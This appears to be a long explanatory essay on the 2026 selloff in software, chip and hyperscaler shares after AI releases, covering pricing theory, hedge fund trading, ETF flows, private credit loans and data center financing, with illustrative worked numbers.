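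Made-up numbers in the simple pricing formula show how this could happen. Two companies each have an expected cash flow of 5 next year, expected growth of 4% and a discount rate of 9%, so each is worth 100. After good news about AI, the AI company's expected growth rises to 4.5%, but its discount rate rises to 10.5%, so its price falls to 83. The older company's expected growth stays at 4% and its discount rate rises to 9.5%, so its price falls to 91. Both prices fall after good news, and the AI company's falls further, as Pástor and Veronesi predict.

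They tested the model on the internet boom and on American railroads before the Civil War. The Nasdaq's sensitivity to the overall market doubled between 1997 and 2002, and both Nasdaq shares and older companies' shares bottomed out in 2002. Railroad shares fell further than other shares before and during 1857, around when they think large-scale adoption became certain.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and reached a different conclusion. Under the standard settings, prices crash only in the simplified version, where the economy must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can switch the outcome from never adopting to adopting now, and the risk jumps. When companies can adopt at any time, good news only brings the expected date a bit closer,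 so risk rises smoothly and share prices climb throughout.

They also looked for the theory's distinctive sign, falling prices while expected profits are still rising. They did not find it in the dot-com crash, when profits fell along with prices. This is a serious problem for the theory as an explanation of crashes.

February 2026 showed something like that sign, since the hyperscalers' profits were growing while their shares fell. But a two-week drop is weak evidence for a process that should take years, and the fear that AI spending won't pay off is a simpler explanation. In mid-February, the S&P 500 was almost unchanged for the year. If AI had suddenly made the whole economy riskier, most other shares should have fallen too.

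Related research examines who owns the winners. Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas showed in 2012 that the returns investors demand reflect the risk of innovation displacing existing firms. In later work, Kogan and others emphasized that innovators and other households only partly share this risk.

This fits AI quite well, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private in February and most people who owned software shares could not buy a stake in them. Displacement could make the owners of private AI companies much richer and public shareholders poorer, even if the total value of all companies rose. Public shareholders did have some indirect stake through the hyperscalers, which owned parts of these companies and had committed $15 billion to Anthropic's May funding round.

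The 40% and 50% figures in the probability example are weights that would explain a price, and because of priced risk they may not match anyone's forecast. Investors who particularly dread displacement might price a software company as if the chance of displacement were 40% when they think it is 30%.

### Share prices around 29 model releases

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied which shares rise when people use more AI. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The data cover 380 trillion tokens between January 2024 and April 2026. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into one index of AI usage growth.

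They then estimated each company's exposure from the previous 13 weeks of share prices:

weekly return = α + β(AI) × AI usage growth + β(market) × market return + error

A company's AI exposure, β(AI), is positive if its shares tend to do better than expected from the market's overall movement in weeks when AI usage grows unusually fast, and negative if they tend to do worse. The measure is not based on what a company sells or whether its managers talk about AI.

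Every week, the researchers sorted companies by exposure into five groups of about 680. The most exposed fifth went on to beat the least exposed fifth by 0.6% a week. The researchers also looked at 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the five trading days after a release, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for well-known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. Reactions to 36 releases by other developers were smaller.

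These results count against the idea that investors always react to AI news by selling everything, because over two years of releases they distinguished between companies fairly consistently. Investors could still have sold indiscriminately in a particular fortnight. The 1.7% gap is also only a difference between two groups, so it would be the same if one rose by 1% and the other fell by 0.7%, or if they fell by 1% and 2.7%.

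The study gives little support to the premise that AI's builders profit when its use grows. If investors believed that, companies that make chips and data center equipment should have clearly positive exposure. The data storage maker Western Digital and the optical component maker Lumentum do, as does the power company NRG Energy. But the chipmakers AMD and ON Semiconductor are among the 15 companies in the S&P 500 with the most negative exposure. The average for high-technology companies is close to zero, and retail has the highest average of any industry.

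That isn't strong evidence against the premise either. An average near zero could hide gains for chipmakers and losses for software companies. Thirteen weekly observations are also very few for estimating three numbers, so any single company's exposure is uncertain, although averaging over two years helps. The method also removes any price movement a share has in common with the overall market. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other giants make up so much of the market that when AI lifts all their shares together, much of the gain may be removed as an ordinary market rise.

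## How selling spread from one group of shares to another

A share can fall because its owners need to sell, even if nobody has changed their mind about the company. This could have happened in at least four ways in February 2026: investors may have sold whatever was falling, hedge funds may have bet against software companies or cut all their positions at once, and index funds may have sold good and bad companies together.

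Most of the evidence comes from banks' prime brokerage desks, which lend money and shares to hedge funds and so can see what those funds trade. Hedge funds are private funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. Each bank sees only its own clients' trades, and the data don't show why anyone traded.

### Momentum selling

Momentum investors buy shares that have been rising and sell shares that have been falling, on the theory that trends continue. Gil Luria, a managing director at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Ford and Reinicke that the rout "self-perpetuates", because falling prices create negative momentum, which leads other people to sell. He gave no figures, but said, "We start with just selling off software, now we're selling everything."

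The best data on momentum fit only part of his account. They cover Wednesday, 4 February, and come from *Tech giants tumble anew in momentum-trade unwind* (Nazareth, 2026).

| Group of shares | Change on 4 February |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs momentum basket | −9.8% |
| Chipmakers | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −1.8% |
| iShares software fund | −1.8% |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 with every company weighted equally | +0.9% |

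The Goldman basket buys recent winners and bets against recent losers. By February, chipmakers were among the winners and software companies among the losers. Chipmakers fell more than twice as far as software companies, which is what happens when funds abandon a momentum trade and sell their winners. If investors had followed the trend, as Luria described, software should have fallen most. The chipmaker AMD's 17% fall after a disappointing forecast also contributed to the chipmakers' decline.

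Momentum recovered from that day. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) found that the strategy gained sharply in developed markets over January and February, because shares that had been falling mostly kept falling. This is consistent with Luria's account of software, but it would also happen if investors gradually became more pessimistic about software for good reasons.

### Short selling

A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it, so the number of shares on loan is a rough measure of bets against a company. Chessum (2026) tracked lending of North American software shares in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*. About 0.6% of the sector's market value was on loan in the summer of 2025, 0.85% at the end of December and 1.2% on 20 January. By this measure, bets against the sector had doubled before Anthropic released the Cowork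 plugins on 30 January.

Goldman's clients then shorted more individual American shares in the week from 30 January to 5 February than in any week since 2016, and short sales outpaced purchases by about two to one, according to Stocktwits' *AI Fear Trade?*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. CNBC's *Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026) cites sources at two large funds who said they were adding to their short bets, especially against companies whose basic automation services AI tools could easily copy. These were targeted bets on disruption, although the account covers only two funds.

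On 24 February, Goldman Sachs clients shorted software and IT services more than any other industries. *US software stocks to keep rebounding, says Goldman Sachs prime brokerage note* (Mackenzie, 2026) reported that short positions in the sector were the largest since the bank's records began in 2016, and ordinary holdings were the smallest.

Short sellers probably made the fall steeper, but they accounted for a small part of the market. The data firm S3 Partners estimated that they had gained $24 billion on software in 2026, while software shares lost $1 trillion in value. A short seller gains what an owner of the same share loses, so their gains equalled only about 2.4% of the loss.

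Short selling is also a poor mechanism for a doom loop. Short sellers make money when prices fall, so nobody forces them to trade. They come under pressure when prices rise, because their potential losses have no upper limit, and they close their bets by buying shares. The record short bets of late February therefore also meant that short sellers would later have to buy a large number of shares.

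### Cutting positions to reduce risk

Many hedge funds limit their total bets to some multiple of their capital. A loss on one group of shares shrinks that capital and can force them to sell others. This is the most direct way for a fall in software shares to spread to chipmakers.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital. It owns $75 million of software shares and $75 million of chip shares, and has shorted $150 million of other shares, such as banks and retailers. Its positions add up to $300 million, or 300% of its capital. Software then falls by 10%, and the fund loses $7.5 million:

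1. Its capital drops to $92.5 million and its positions to $292.5 million, which is now 316% of capital.
2. To get back to 300%, it has to cut its positions by $15 million.
3. If it trims everything by the same proportion, it sells $3.5 million of software and $3.8 million of chip shares, and buys back $7.7 million of the shares it had shorted.

The fund sells chip shares even though there is no bad news about chips, and its purchases help push up bank and retail shares. If many funds did this at once, the market would move much as it did on 4 February, when chip and software shares fell but most others rose.

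Funds had losses to react to that day. According to a Goldman note that Mackenzie cited in an earlier report, funds specializing in technology, media and telecoms lost up to 2.78%. The stock portfolios of multi-strategy funds, which combine many kinds of trading, lost 1.9% on their worst day since April 2025. Goldman said hedge funds had lost money trying to get out of concentrated holdings that many of them shared.

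Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make machines for chipmakers, were among the most crowded large American holdings in February, while Oracle was among the most crowded shorts, according to Hazeltree's *Hedge Funds Short Enterprise Software Stocks Amid AI SaaS-pocalypse* (2026). When funds that own the same shares all cut their positions, they have to find buyers outside their group, and prices fall further.

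Bloomberg's *Chaotic Market Burns Array of Hedge Fund Strategies in February* attributed some of the month's worst hedge fund results to crowding in health care as well as technology. Few people saw Claude plugins as a threat to drugmakers, so the health care losses are good evidence that some prices moved because of who owned the shares.

Still, the losses were small, and multi-strategy funds remained up 3.9% for the year after that Wednesday. Over February, Citadel lost 1.7% and Millennium 1.3%, while an index of such funds gained 0.2%. Some funds gained from the selloff, including Brummer, which reported substantial profits from shorting software stocks (Brummer, 2026).

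The trading data also don't fit the idea that funds were cutting all their positions, since that would have meant buying back the shares they had shorted. Goldman's clients instead reduced their holdings and added to their shorts, making the week to 19 February their heaviest week of net selling since April 2025 (Hedgeweek, 2026). They sold financial companies most, but were net buyers of energy, health care and consumer staples. *Options traders pile into tech hedges after software rout* (Goyder, 2026) put the funds' net exposure to software (holdings minus shorts) at a record low of 4.2%, down from 7% at the start of the year.

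After 4 February, JPMorgan thought funds were quite likely to cut their borrowing further, according to Wallstreetcn's *Hedge funds experienced their worst day in months this week* (2026). Any further cuts didn't last. Sen and Zhen reported that hedge funds' total positions were 312.5% of their capital in March, close to a record and up 3.9 percentage points in a month. That implies about 309% at the end of February, so funds had mostly changed what they owned and shorted without much reducing the total size of their positions.

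### Baskets and index funds

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. When more investors want to leave a fund than join it, trading firms return fund shares in exchange for the basket. They usually then sell the shares of every company in it, whether or not AI threatens that company.

Dubach reports that a JPMorgan analyst blamed the software rout partly on basket selling by traders who exploit gaps between the price of an index and the prices of its members. The analyst also blamed computer-driven cuts in positions and a shortage of buyers when passive funds sell. Dubach adds that the iShares software fund had its busiest trading day in 25 years. Dubach's account is second-hand, and heavy trading doesn't show that the fund had to sell any of its holdings, because most ETF trades pass the fund's shares between investors.

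S&P Global found that the iShares software fund took in $3.4 billion of new money in February. *ETF Trends from the RBC Capital Markets Trading Floor* (Grimba, 2026) put the figure at nearly $5 billion, the fund's largest monthly inflow ever, even though its price fell by 10%. These inflows led to purchases of software shares over the month, rather than sales. Some of the money may not have come from investors who expected prices to rise, since dealers sometimes create new ETF shares to lend to short sellers. The monthly totals could also hide withdrawals during the worst days.

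Basket selling is more plausible for two other funds. Investors withdrew $5.3 billion from the largest Nasdaq 100 fund, which holds chipmakers, hyperscalers and software companies together, and $3.7 billion from a fund of financial companies. Two S&P 500 funds also lost a combined $15.6 billion, but a third took in $16.6 billion, so these flows caused little net selling.

Options can also spread selling across an index. By 5 February, options that insure against a 10% fall in the Nasdaq 100 fund were more expensive relative to bets on a rally than at any time since March 2020. Banks that sell these options often short the index to protect themselves, and have to short more as it falls. Goyder gives the price of the options but not how much the banks shorted, so the size of this effect is unknown.

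### The correlation test

Gupta tested how closely the biggest companies' shares move together. J.P. Morgan Private Bank drew thousands of random groups of ten companies from the S&P 500 and calculated the correlation between each pair of companies in a group. A correlation of 1 means two shares always move in step, and 0 means their moves are unrelated. The ten largest companies in the index moved together more closely than about 99% of the random groups.

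Most of the ten earn much of their money from AI-related business, so bad news about AI can hit all of them, and a large part of the index, on the same day. Gupta used the result to warn investors about this risk, and it is persuasive for that purpose.

It is much weaker evidence of indiscriminate selling. A random group might contain a utility, a drugmaker, a railroad and a restaurant chain, which have little in common. Ten oil companies or ten banks would probably also beat nearly all such groups, because the same news affects their profits. To show that trading itself made the giants' shares move together, the test would have to compare them with companies that have equally similar businesses but different owners.

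There were several reasons for the shares of chipmakers and hyperscalers to fall along with software shares. Funds that had lost money on software also held these shares, as did the index funds that investors were leaving. The companies also had bad news of their own, including AMD's forecast and Alphabet's spending plan. In some cases, selling spread from a company to its owner. SoftBank's shares fell in Tokyo because it owns most of Arm, whose forecast had disappointed investors.

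### Where the money went

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which serves the world's central banks, found that investors in the United States had moved out of the giant technology companies and into value shares, which are cheap relative to profits or assets. Shares in small companies outperformed those in large ones, and banks, energy, industrials, consumer staples and materials led the gains. The BIS review covers late 2025 to early March, which may be why it lists banks among the winners even though hedge funds were selling shares in financial companies in February.

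Investors also moved money within technology. Chessum found that since the start of the year they had been shifting from software to chip and memory companies, which they expected to benefit from AI spending. The shift had become more pronounced by late May. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman Sachs just ran some ugly numbers on the SaaSPocalypse* that hedge funds were dumping software shares and buying heavily into chipmakers.

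MSCI concluded that investors distinguished much less between companies within software, and had repriced the whole industry. But its method doesn't really test this. MSCI compared American shares with shares in the rest of the world, and found that software was one of several industries behind the American market's lag. Software contributed to that lag mostly because of how much of the American market it makes up, and only slightly because American software companies did worse than foreign ones. That result doesn't show much about differences among American software companies, and Tunguz found that the faster-growing ones had risen.

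Despite these moves, the S&P 500 fell only 0.87% in February, according to Cboe's *Index Insights* (2026). Cboe's index of ten large technology and growth companies fell more than 7.6%, but the version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally gained 3.4%.

Arithmetic explains most of this. According to the BIS, seven giant technology companies made up nearly 35% of the S&P 500. A 7.6% fall in that share of the index would lower the index by about 2.7%. The other 65% would have to rise by only about 2.8% for the index to end the month down 0.87%.

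Volatility, which measures how much prices swing, works in a similar way. For an index of *N* equally weighted shares that all have the same volatility σ and the same correlation ρ with each other,

index volatility = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

With 500 shares, the formula gives these results:

| Volatility of each share | Correlation between shares | Volatility of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | 13% |
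| 50% | 0.10 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.15 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 28% |

When correlation between shares is low, most of their moves cancel out in the index, so each share's volatility can rise by ten percentage points while the index's rises by only three. The BIS found that single-stock volatility rose far more than index volatility. Bloomberg's *Option Pros Trade Index Versus Index to Play Huge Stock Rotation* (2026) reported that options prices implied wider differences between shares' returns over the coming year than at any time since around the 2008 financial crisis.

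Cboe uses options prices to estimate the average correlation between large companies' shares. Its measure rose from near 10 in late January to just above 15 at the end of February, on a scale where 100 means all shares move in step. That is a large relative increase, but 15 is still low, and the measure would be much higher in a general panic, when investors sell nearly everything.

Most of the rotation was probably deliberate. Some of the rise in banks and retailers may have come from funds cutting their positions, since they buy back shares they had shorted. But this buying usually lasts for days, and the gains in other shares lasted all month. Ordinary investors also put $15 billion into value ETFs, by Grimba's count, the most since 2022.

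### What a price loop would look like

In a price loop, a fall in price forces some investors to sell, which lowers the price further. Three signs would distinguish this from investors changing their minds about the shares: the selling would continue without fresh news, many sellers would have little choice, and the price would recover once they finished, because expected profits had not changed.

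Silver went through a loop of this kind in late January. Its price doubled in 2025, rose another 50% in January, then fell about 30% in a single day. The BIS attributes part of the crash to leveraged ETFs, which promise investors a multiple of each day's price change. A fund with $100 million of capital that promises double the change holds $200 million of silver contracts. If silver falls 10%, the fund loses $20 million, leaving it with $80 million of capital and $180 million of contracts. It should now hold only $160 million of contracts, so it has to sell $20 million of them into a falling market. Exchanges also demanded more collateral from traders who had borrowed, and those who couldn't provide it had to sell.

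In software, the signs are much less clear. Some AI announcement came out nearly every day in February, so it is hard to tell whether selling continued without news. Hedge funds' losses were too small to force many of them to keep selling for weeks, and the largest software ETF was taking in money.

The iShares software fund fell 35% from its September high to 23 February and then gained 14% by about 10 March, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Some of the gain came from funds closing their bets. Short positions had been at a 17-year high at the end of February, by Deutsche Bank's count, and a Goldman basket that tracks software against chipmakers gained about 9% in early March as investors bought back software shares and sold crowded chip holdings.

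But there was also real news. On 24 February Anthropic announced tools that work with existing software, and the next day Salesforce said it was raising its share buyback authorization to $50 billion. Analysts had raised their forecast for software companies' 2026 earnings growth from 17% at the end of 2025 to 21%. A trader at Jefferies said investors who buy only to hold were buying twice as many software shares as they sold, so short sellers weren't the only buyers.

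The war in the Middle East further complicates the test. American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began at the end of February, and the software fund rose 7.9% in the first full week of the conflict, which accounted for more than half of its rebound. Dow Jones' *Big Tech Stocks Are Quietly Gaining Momentum* (2026) attributed the rise in big technology shares to investors seeking safety as oil briefly passed $100 a barrel. The war also led funds to close crowded trades. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Hedge Funds Hit by Worst Drawdown Since April* (2026) reported that funds trading individual shares lost money partly because they owned too little software. The clearest sign of a loop in software therefore comes from the rebound, when rising prices hurt short sellers and gave them a reason to buy.

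The software fund then lost its rebound, and by 9 April it had closed below its February low, Bloomberg reported. If the fund had started at 100 in September, it would have dropped to 65, recovered to 74 and then fallen below 65 again. If forced selling had been the main cause of the February fall, most of the rebound should have lasted.

The war may also have contributed to the new low. Hedge funds sold global shares in March at the fastest pace in 13 years, mostly through short sales, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Bail From Global Stocks at Fastest Pace in 13 Years* (2026). Reuters' *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks* (2026) reported that global share prices had fallen 8% since February and that government bond yields had risen sharply because investors expected more inflation. Higher yields raise the discount rate, which hurts companies whose profits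 lie far in the future.

But the war can't explain why software did worse than the rest of technology. *Best Performing Sector During the Iran Conflict May Surprise You* (Buchbinder, 2026) found that American technology shares gained 5.9% between the end of February and 14 April, while application software fell about 5%. Analysts had raised their forecasts for the technology sector's 2026 earnings by more than 6% since 1 March, so trading effects aren't needed to explain the sector's recovery.

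The fall in chip shares on 4 February is the best candidate for a downward loop. Funds were trying to leave crowded holdings, prices fell hard, and technology shares as a whole later recovered. The episode seems to have lasted days. Software shares kept falling for months, despite a wave of short covering and record purchases by ETF investors. Their decline looks much more like a lasting change in what investors expected from these companies.

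Hedge funds can sell heavily while remaining optimistic about AI. In July, Goldman Sachs recorded their largest cumulative selling of technology shares in its data, larger than anything in February. Vincent Lin, who helps run the bank's analysis of hedge fund trading, attributed the selling to crowded trades and high volatility, and found that the funds were still bullish on AI.

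## How disruption could weaken the payback on AI spending

Most investors who sold shares in software companies and hyperscalers in February 2026 had a separate reason for each sale. But both kinds of company share some lenders and ultimately depend on people with salaries to spend. If AI ruined many software companies and replaced many office workers, data centers could also earn less for their owners.

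### Private credit's loans to software companies

Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds rather than by banks or public bond markets. These funds liked software companies because subscriptions bring in steady revenue and customers rarely switch. The BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), published on 16 March, put their loans to software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies at over $500 billion by the end of 2025, up from almost $8 billion in 2015. The 2025 total was 19% of all direct loans, which funds negotiate with the borrower.

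Software's true share of loans may be higher than reported. Wallstreetcn's *New "Subprime Crisis"?* (2026) cited a Bloomberg review which found that seven large lending funds had listed at least $9 billion of software loans under other industries.

A software company owns little that a lender can seize. Gregory Bedrosian, who runs the investment bank Drake Star, told S&P Global that lenders to these companies rely on recurring revenue and growth, and that lending standards had sometimes been too loose. *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) explains that some lenders even lent to companies with little or no operating profit. Under the terms of such loans, lenders test the borrower's subscription revenue at first and its profit only later.

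Suppose the vendor in the earlier example, whose profit fell from 20 to 10 when customers gave up seats, also owes 120 at 10% interest. It has to pay its lenders 12 a year, which its profit used to cover but no longer does. Its debt has also gone from 6 times earnings to 12 times, although it hasn't borrowed anything more. (The 10% is realistic. Calero, which makes software for managing expenses, borrowed in 2026 at 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and such rates were near 4%.)

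Loan investors marked prices down before many borrowers had reached that point. In the four weeks to 4 February, $17.7 billion of American technology companies' loans fell to distressed prices, which are so low that they suggest buyers see a serious risk of default. This brought the total to about $46.9 billion, most of it owed by SaaS companies, according to Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026). Investors trade these loans with each other, but most private credit loans aren't traded, so their prices react more slowly.

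New lending to software companies also stalled for a time. Aaj TV's *Software companies face higher borrowing costs, tougher scrutiny as AI threatens businesses* reported that no software company had a leveraged loan (a loan to an already indebted company) on offer in February. Team.blue, a European digital services company, postponed a plan to extend a €1.35 billion loan. UBS thought defaults on leveraged loans would rise 3% to 5% if disruption came quickly, while markets expected 1% to 2%, according to Tracy and Azhar.

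To see how private lenders were doing, the BIS looked at business development companies (BDCs), funds that make about a fifth of direct loans in the United States. Many are listed on an exchange, and their shares fell by about 10% on average between October 2025 and February 2026, while software shares fell by almost 30%. BDCs with high exposure to software did about 5 percentage points worse than those with low exposure.

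The 5-point gap is better evidence about AI than the 10% fall, because interest rates and other worries affect all BDCs. Software losses alone would have to be severe to explain the full 10%. Suppose a BDC has $100 of shareholders' money, borrows another $100, and lends 15% of the total, or $30, to software companies. A third of those loans would have to be worthless to cost shareholders $10.

### Blue Owl and the rush to withdraw

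Other BDCs do not trade on an exchange. Their investors can leave only by selling shares back to the fund at net asset value, the fund's own estimate of what its loans are worth per share. These funds usually buy back up to 5% of their shares each quarter.

If that estimate is too high, investors have a reason to leave early. Suppose a fund has 100 investors with one share each and values the shares at $100, but they are really worth $90. If 20 investors leave at $100, the other 80 share the remaining $7,000, or $87.50 each. With the 5% limit, only five can leave, and the other 95 have about $89.50 each. The limit protects those who stay, but it can make investors hurry to join the queue. Wharton finance researchers Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng found in a new paper, summarized in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026), that heavy withdrawal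 requests, hard-to-sell loans and expensive bank borrowing had created run-like conditions in these funds.

Blue Owl, a large private credit manager, became the best-known case. On 18 February it told investors in one of its unlisted funds, Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, that they could no longer sell shares back each quarter. The fund would instead pay them as borrowers repaid loans or it sold assets, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Halts Redemptions on Private Credit Retail Fund* (2026). Blue Owl's own shares fell 5.9% the next day, and Bloomberg's *Asset Manager Shares Sink as Blue Owl Curbs Fund Redemptions* (2026) reported that Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR fell too.

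Commentators soon blamed the fund's troubles on software debt. That is doubtful, because the fund had stopped buying back shares in November 2025, months before the February selloff, according to Morningstar's *Blue Owl offers a harsh lesson for semiliquid fund investors*. Blue Owl had also tried to merge it with a listed fund in 2025, which would have left some investors with losses. The company rejected the word "halting" and said the fund had a limited life from the start, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Blue Owl insists changes to OBDC II redemptions ‘not halting’ liquidity* (2026).

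The rating agency KBRA reports in *Private Credit* that the fund also sold $600 million of loans at 99.7% of their face value and planned to return about 30% of its net assets to shareholders. A fund full of failing loans could hardly have sold so many at that price. But it may have sold its best loans first, so the price is weaker evidence about the loans it kept.

Withdrawal requests grew after February. Requests at the ten largest unlisted business development companies (BDCs) averaged 13% of assets in the first quarter and 14% in the second, and most managers limited payouts, according to Randall (2026), in *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges*. Investors still took out $12.7 billion in the first half of the year. Kelly (2026), in *After a tough year, are private credit funds and BDCs in line*, attributed the rush to withdraw partly to the threat from AI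 and partly to several bankruptcies in 2025.

Defaults also rose, but most were outside software. Fitch's private credit default rate reached a record 6% in the second quarter, and Randall found the troubled loans concentrated in healthcare and in businesses exposed to oil prices. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which measures defaults differently, put them at 1.5% of outstanding loans in the third quarter, up from 0.8%. Noto (2026), in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*, reported that healthcare had the highest rate, followed by consumer companies. About 98% of the increase came from companies that broke a loan condition, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings, which lenders often waive after a breach.

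Lenders have let some software companies repay later instead of making them find new loans, which may partly explain why defaults in the sector are low. An extension prevents a default at the original deadline, but the borrower still owes the money. Proofpoint, a security software company, extended $4.3 billion of loans in July, and Sophos did the same with $1.66 billion and €450 million in the autumn.

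By November, fund managers were telling analysts that withdrawals could fall below 5% of assets in the first half of 2027. The managers sell these funds, so their forecast is weak evidence, but higher interest rates on new loans make the funds more attractive to investors.

### How data centers borrow from the same funds

The hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025. They also began to borrow in ways that keep most of the debt off their balance sheets, as the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) described. The usual arrangement works like this:

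1. Investors set up a separate company to build or buy a data center. The hyperscaler typically holds a minority stake.
2. The new company borrows most of the money, often from private credit funds and insurers.
3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, or promises to buy computing power for years. It may also guarantee some of the payments.
4. The new company uses the rent to pay interest and repay its lenders.

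The hyperscaler gets its data center without a large initial payment, and its accounts show annual rent instead of capex. The BIS called this "shadow borrowing" because a promise to pay rent for many years is much like debt. Investors who look only at a hyperscaler's reported capex and debt will therefore underestimate what it owes.

The BIS named three ways in which trouble could spread through these arrangements. The new companies might struggle to replace maturing loans, private credit funds might become less willing to lend, or lenders might call on the hyperscalers' guarantees. Software losses could cause the second, because a fund that has lost money on software loans, and whose investors want their money back, has less to lend to anyone.

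Blue Owl lends to software companies, and one of its own companies is developing a data center in New Mexico for Oracle. But its software loans and data centers are largely in different funds with different investors, so a loss in one doesn't automatically reduce the money in the other.

### Whether software losses made AI finance dearer

Data center finance became more expensive in 2026. Lichtenberg reported that hyperscalers' bond spreads, the extra interest investors demand over government bonds, were already at a three-year high in February. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that by November the spread on their ten-year debt had widened by about half a percentage point for the year, compared with a fifth of a point for industrial companies unconnected to AI. Some banks had become reluctant to finance deals even when Google or Anthropic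 backed them.

Investors demanded much higher yields from riskier builders. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has about $50 billion of debt, fell so far in October that some yielded 15% to 16%, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). CoreWeave would pay 15% only on new borrowing, but at that rate interest on $50 billion would be $7.5 billion a year.

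Lenders gave several reasons for their caution but did not cite losses on software loans. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Reuters that investors had already lent AI builders about as much as they wanted to lend. Reuters also cited November's fall in share prices and the chance that the new Congress would restrict data centers. In October, Wallstreetcn had cited the large supply of new bonds, higher yields on government debt, and Oracle's attempt to suspend its obligations in New Mexico, where the power supply was delayed.

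The total supply of private credit did not shrink either. Small investors were trying to withdraw their money, but pension funds, endowments and other institutions were investing more. Private credit funds raised $190 billion in the first half of 2026, 53% more than a year earlier, according to Randall. Lenders also moved away from software, whose share of direct lending to companies owned by private equity firms fell from 22% to 15% by volume, Vukelj found. If some of that money went to data centers, which have buildings and chips that a lender can seize, disruption would have made AI finance cheaper.

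| Step | Evidence in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software companies lose revenue to AI | Growth slowed, but large vendors' revenue kept rising | Mostly conjecture |
| Their loans lose value | $17.7 billion of technology loans became distressed in four weeks | Observed |
| Investors withdraw from lending funds | Requests reached 13–14% of assets at the largest unlisted BDCs | Observed, with software as one cause |
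| Funds have less to lend | Fundraising rose by 53% | Not observed |
| Data center finance gets dearer | Spreads widened, most of all for risky builders | Observed, but for other reported reasons |
| The return on AI spending falls | Some builders dropped planned bond sales | Conjecture |

Even if every step in this chain occurred, higher borrowing costs would do little harm to a strong company. In the earlier example, owners who spent $600 billion on equipment that lasts five years needed $158 billion of cash a year to earn 10%. If lenders and shareholders demanded 11%, the owners would need $162 billion, less than 3% more, because most of the yearly payment goes toward recovering the original cost.

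A developer that expects to earn 12% on a data center has little reason to build it if loans cost almost as much. A shortage of credit would matter more, because companies that need to replace old loans would be in trouble, and so would the builders and chipmakers that supply them. But if weaker rivals couldn't borrow to build, Microsoft or Alphabet would face less competition and could earn a better return on their existing data centers.

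A shock could also start with AI and spread to software. In its June annual report, the BIS warned that disappointing returns could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and that a sharp fall in AI prices could bring on a wider credit crunch (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*). Software companies with loans to renew would then suffer even if they had lost no customers to AI. The investment firm Carlyle saw a parallel between software loans and AI data center loans, and advised funds to cap their exposure to data centers before it grew as concentrated as their software loans had.

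### Jobs and advertising revenue

Disruption could also hurt the hyperscalers' customers. According to Lichtenberg, Bank of America's European strategists warned on 20 February that job losses from AI could backfire on the hyperscalers, which depend on advertising to consumers. American payrolls had grown by only 0.1% in three months. The strategists associated that rate with the end of earlier bull markets, including those of 2000 and 2007.

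The strategists also questioned the profit forecasts behind share prices. Analysts expected global earnings per share to grow by 17% a year for five years, which would more than double them. In the past, profits have grown that fast only when margins started low, but in early 2026 margins were at a record high. Analysts also assumed that technology companies' gains from AI would not reduce existing profits elsewhere. The strategists said investors were rethinking this assumption most, as the sharp falls in software, insurance and wealth management shares showed.

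However, their note also cited a Congressional Budget Office forecast that AI would raise productivity by only 0.1% a year over the next decade. If that is right, AI won't replace many workers, and the danger to advertising mostly disappears. But the hyperscalers would have a different problem, because customers wouldn't pay much for such a small improvement.

The advertising argument fits Meta and Alphabet much better than Microsoft, which sells mainly to businesses. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising. If advertisers cut their budgets by 4%, Meta's revenue would fall by about $8 billion. Its data centers would cost the same to run, so its operating income would fall by about the same amount, or roughly a tenth. The drop in revenue would still be much smaller than the increase of more than a fifth that Meta planned for 2026.

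### Citrini's fictional crisis

Two days after the Bank of America note, on Sunday, 22 February, a small research firm published a much darker version of the argument. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with the investor Alap Shah, takes the form of a memo from June 2028. Citrini called it a scenario and not a prediction. The companies in it are real, but the events are invented:

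1. In 2026, companies find that AI coding tools can copy much of the software they rent. Most keep their vendors but use the threat to demand lower prices, and one wins a 30% discount.
2. Customers cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their ServiceNow seats. ServiceNow dismisses employees and spends the savings on AI.
3. In early 2027, AI agents start to shop for consumers. They find the lowest prices, ignore brands and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that profited from customers' laziness.
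4. Former office workers spend less or take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down wages there as well. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to save money and dismiss more people. A recession begins by the second quarter of 2027.
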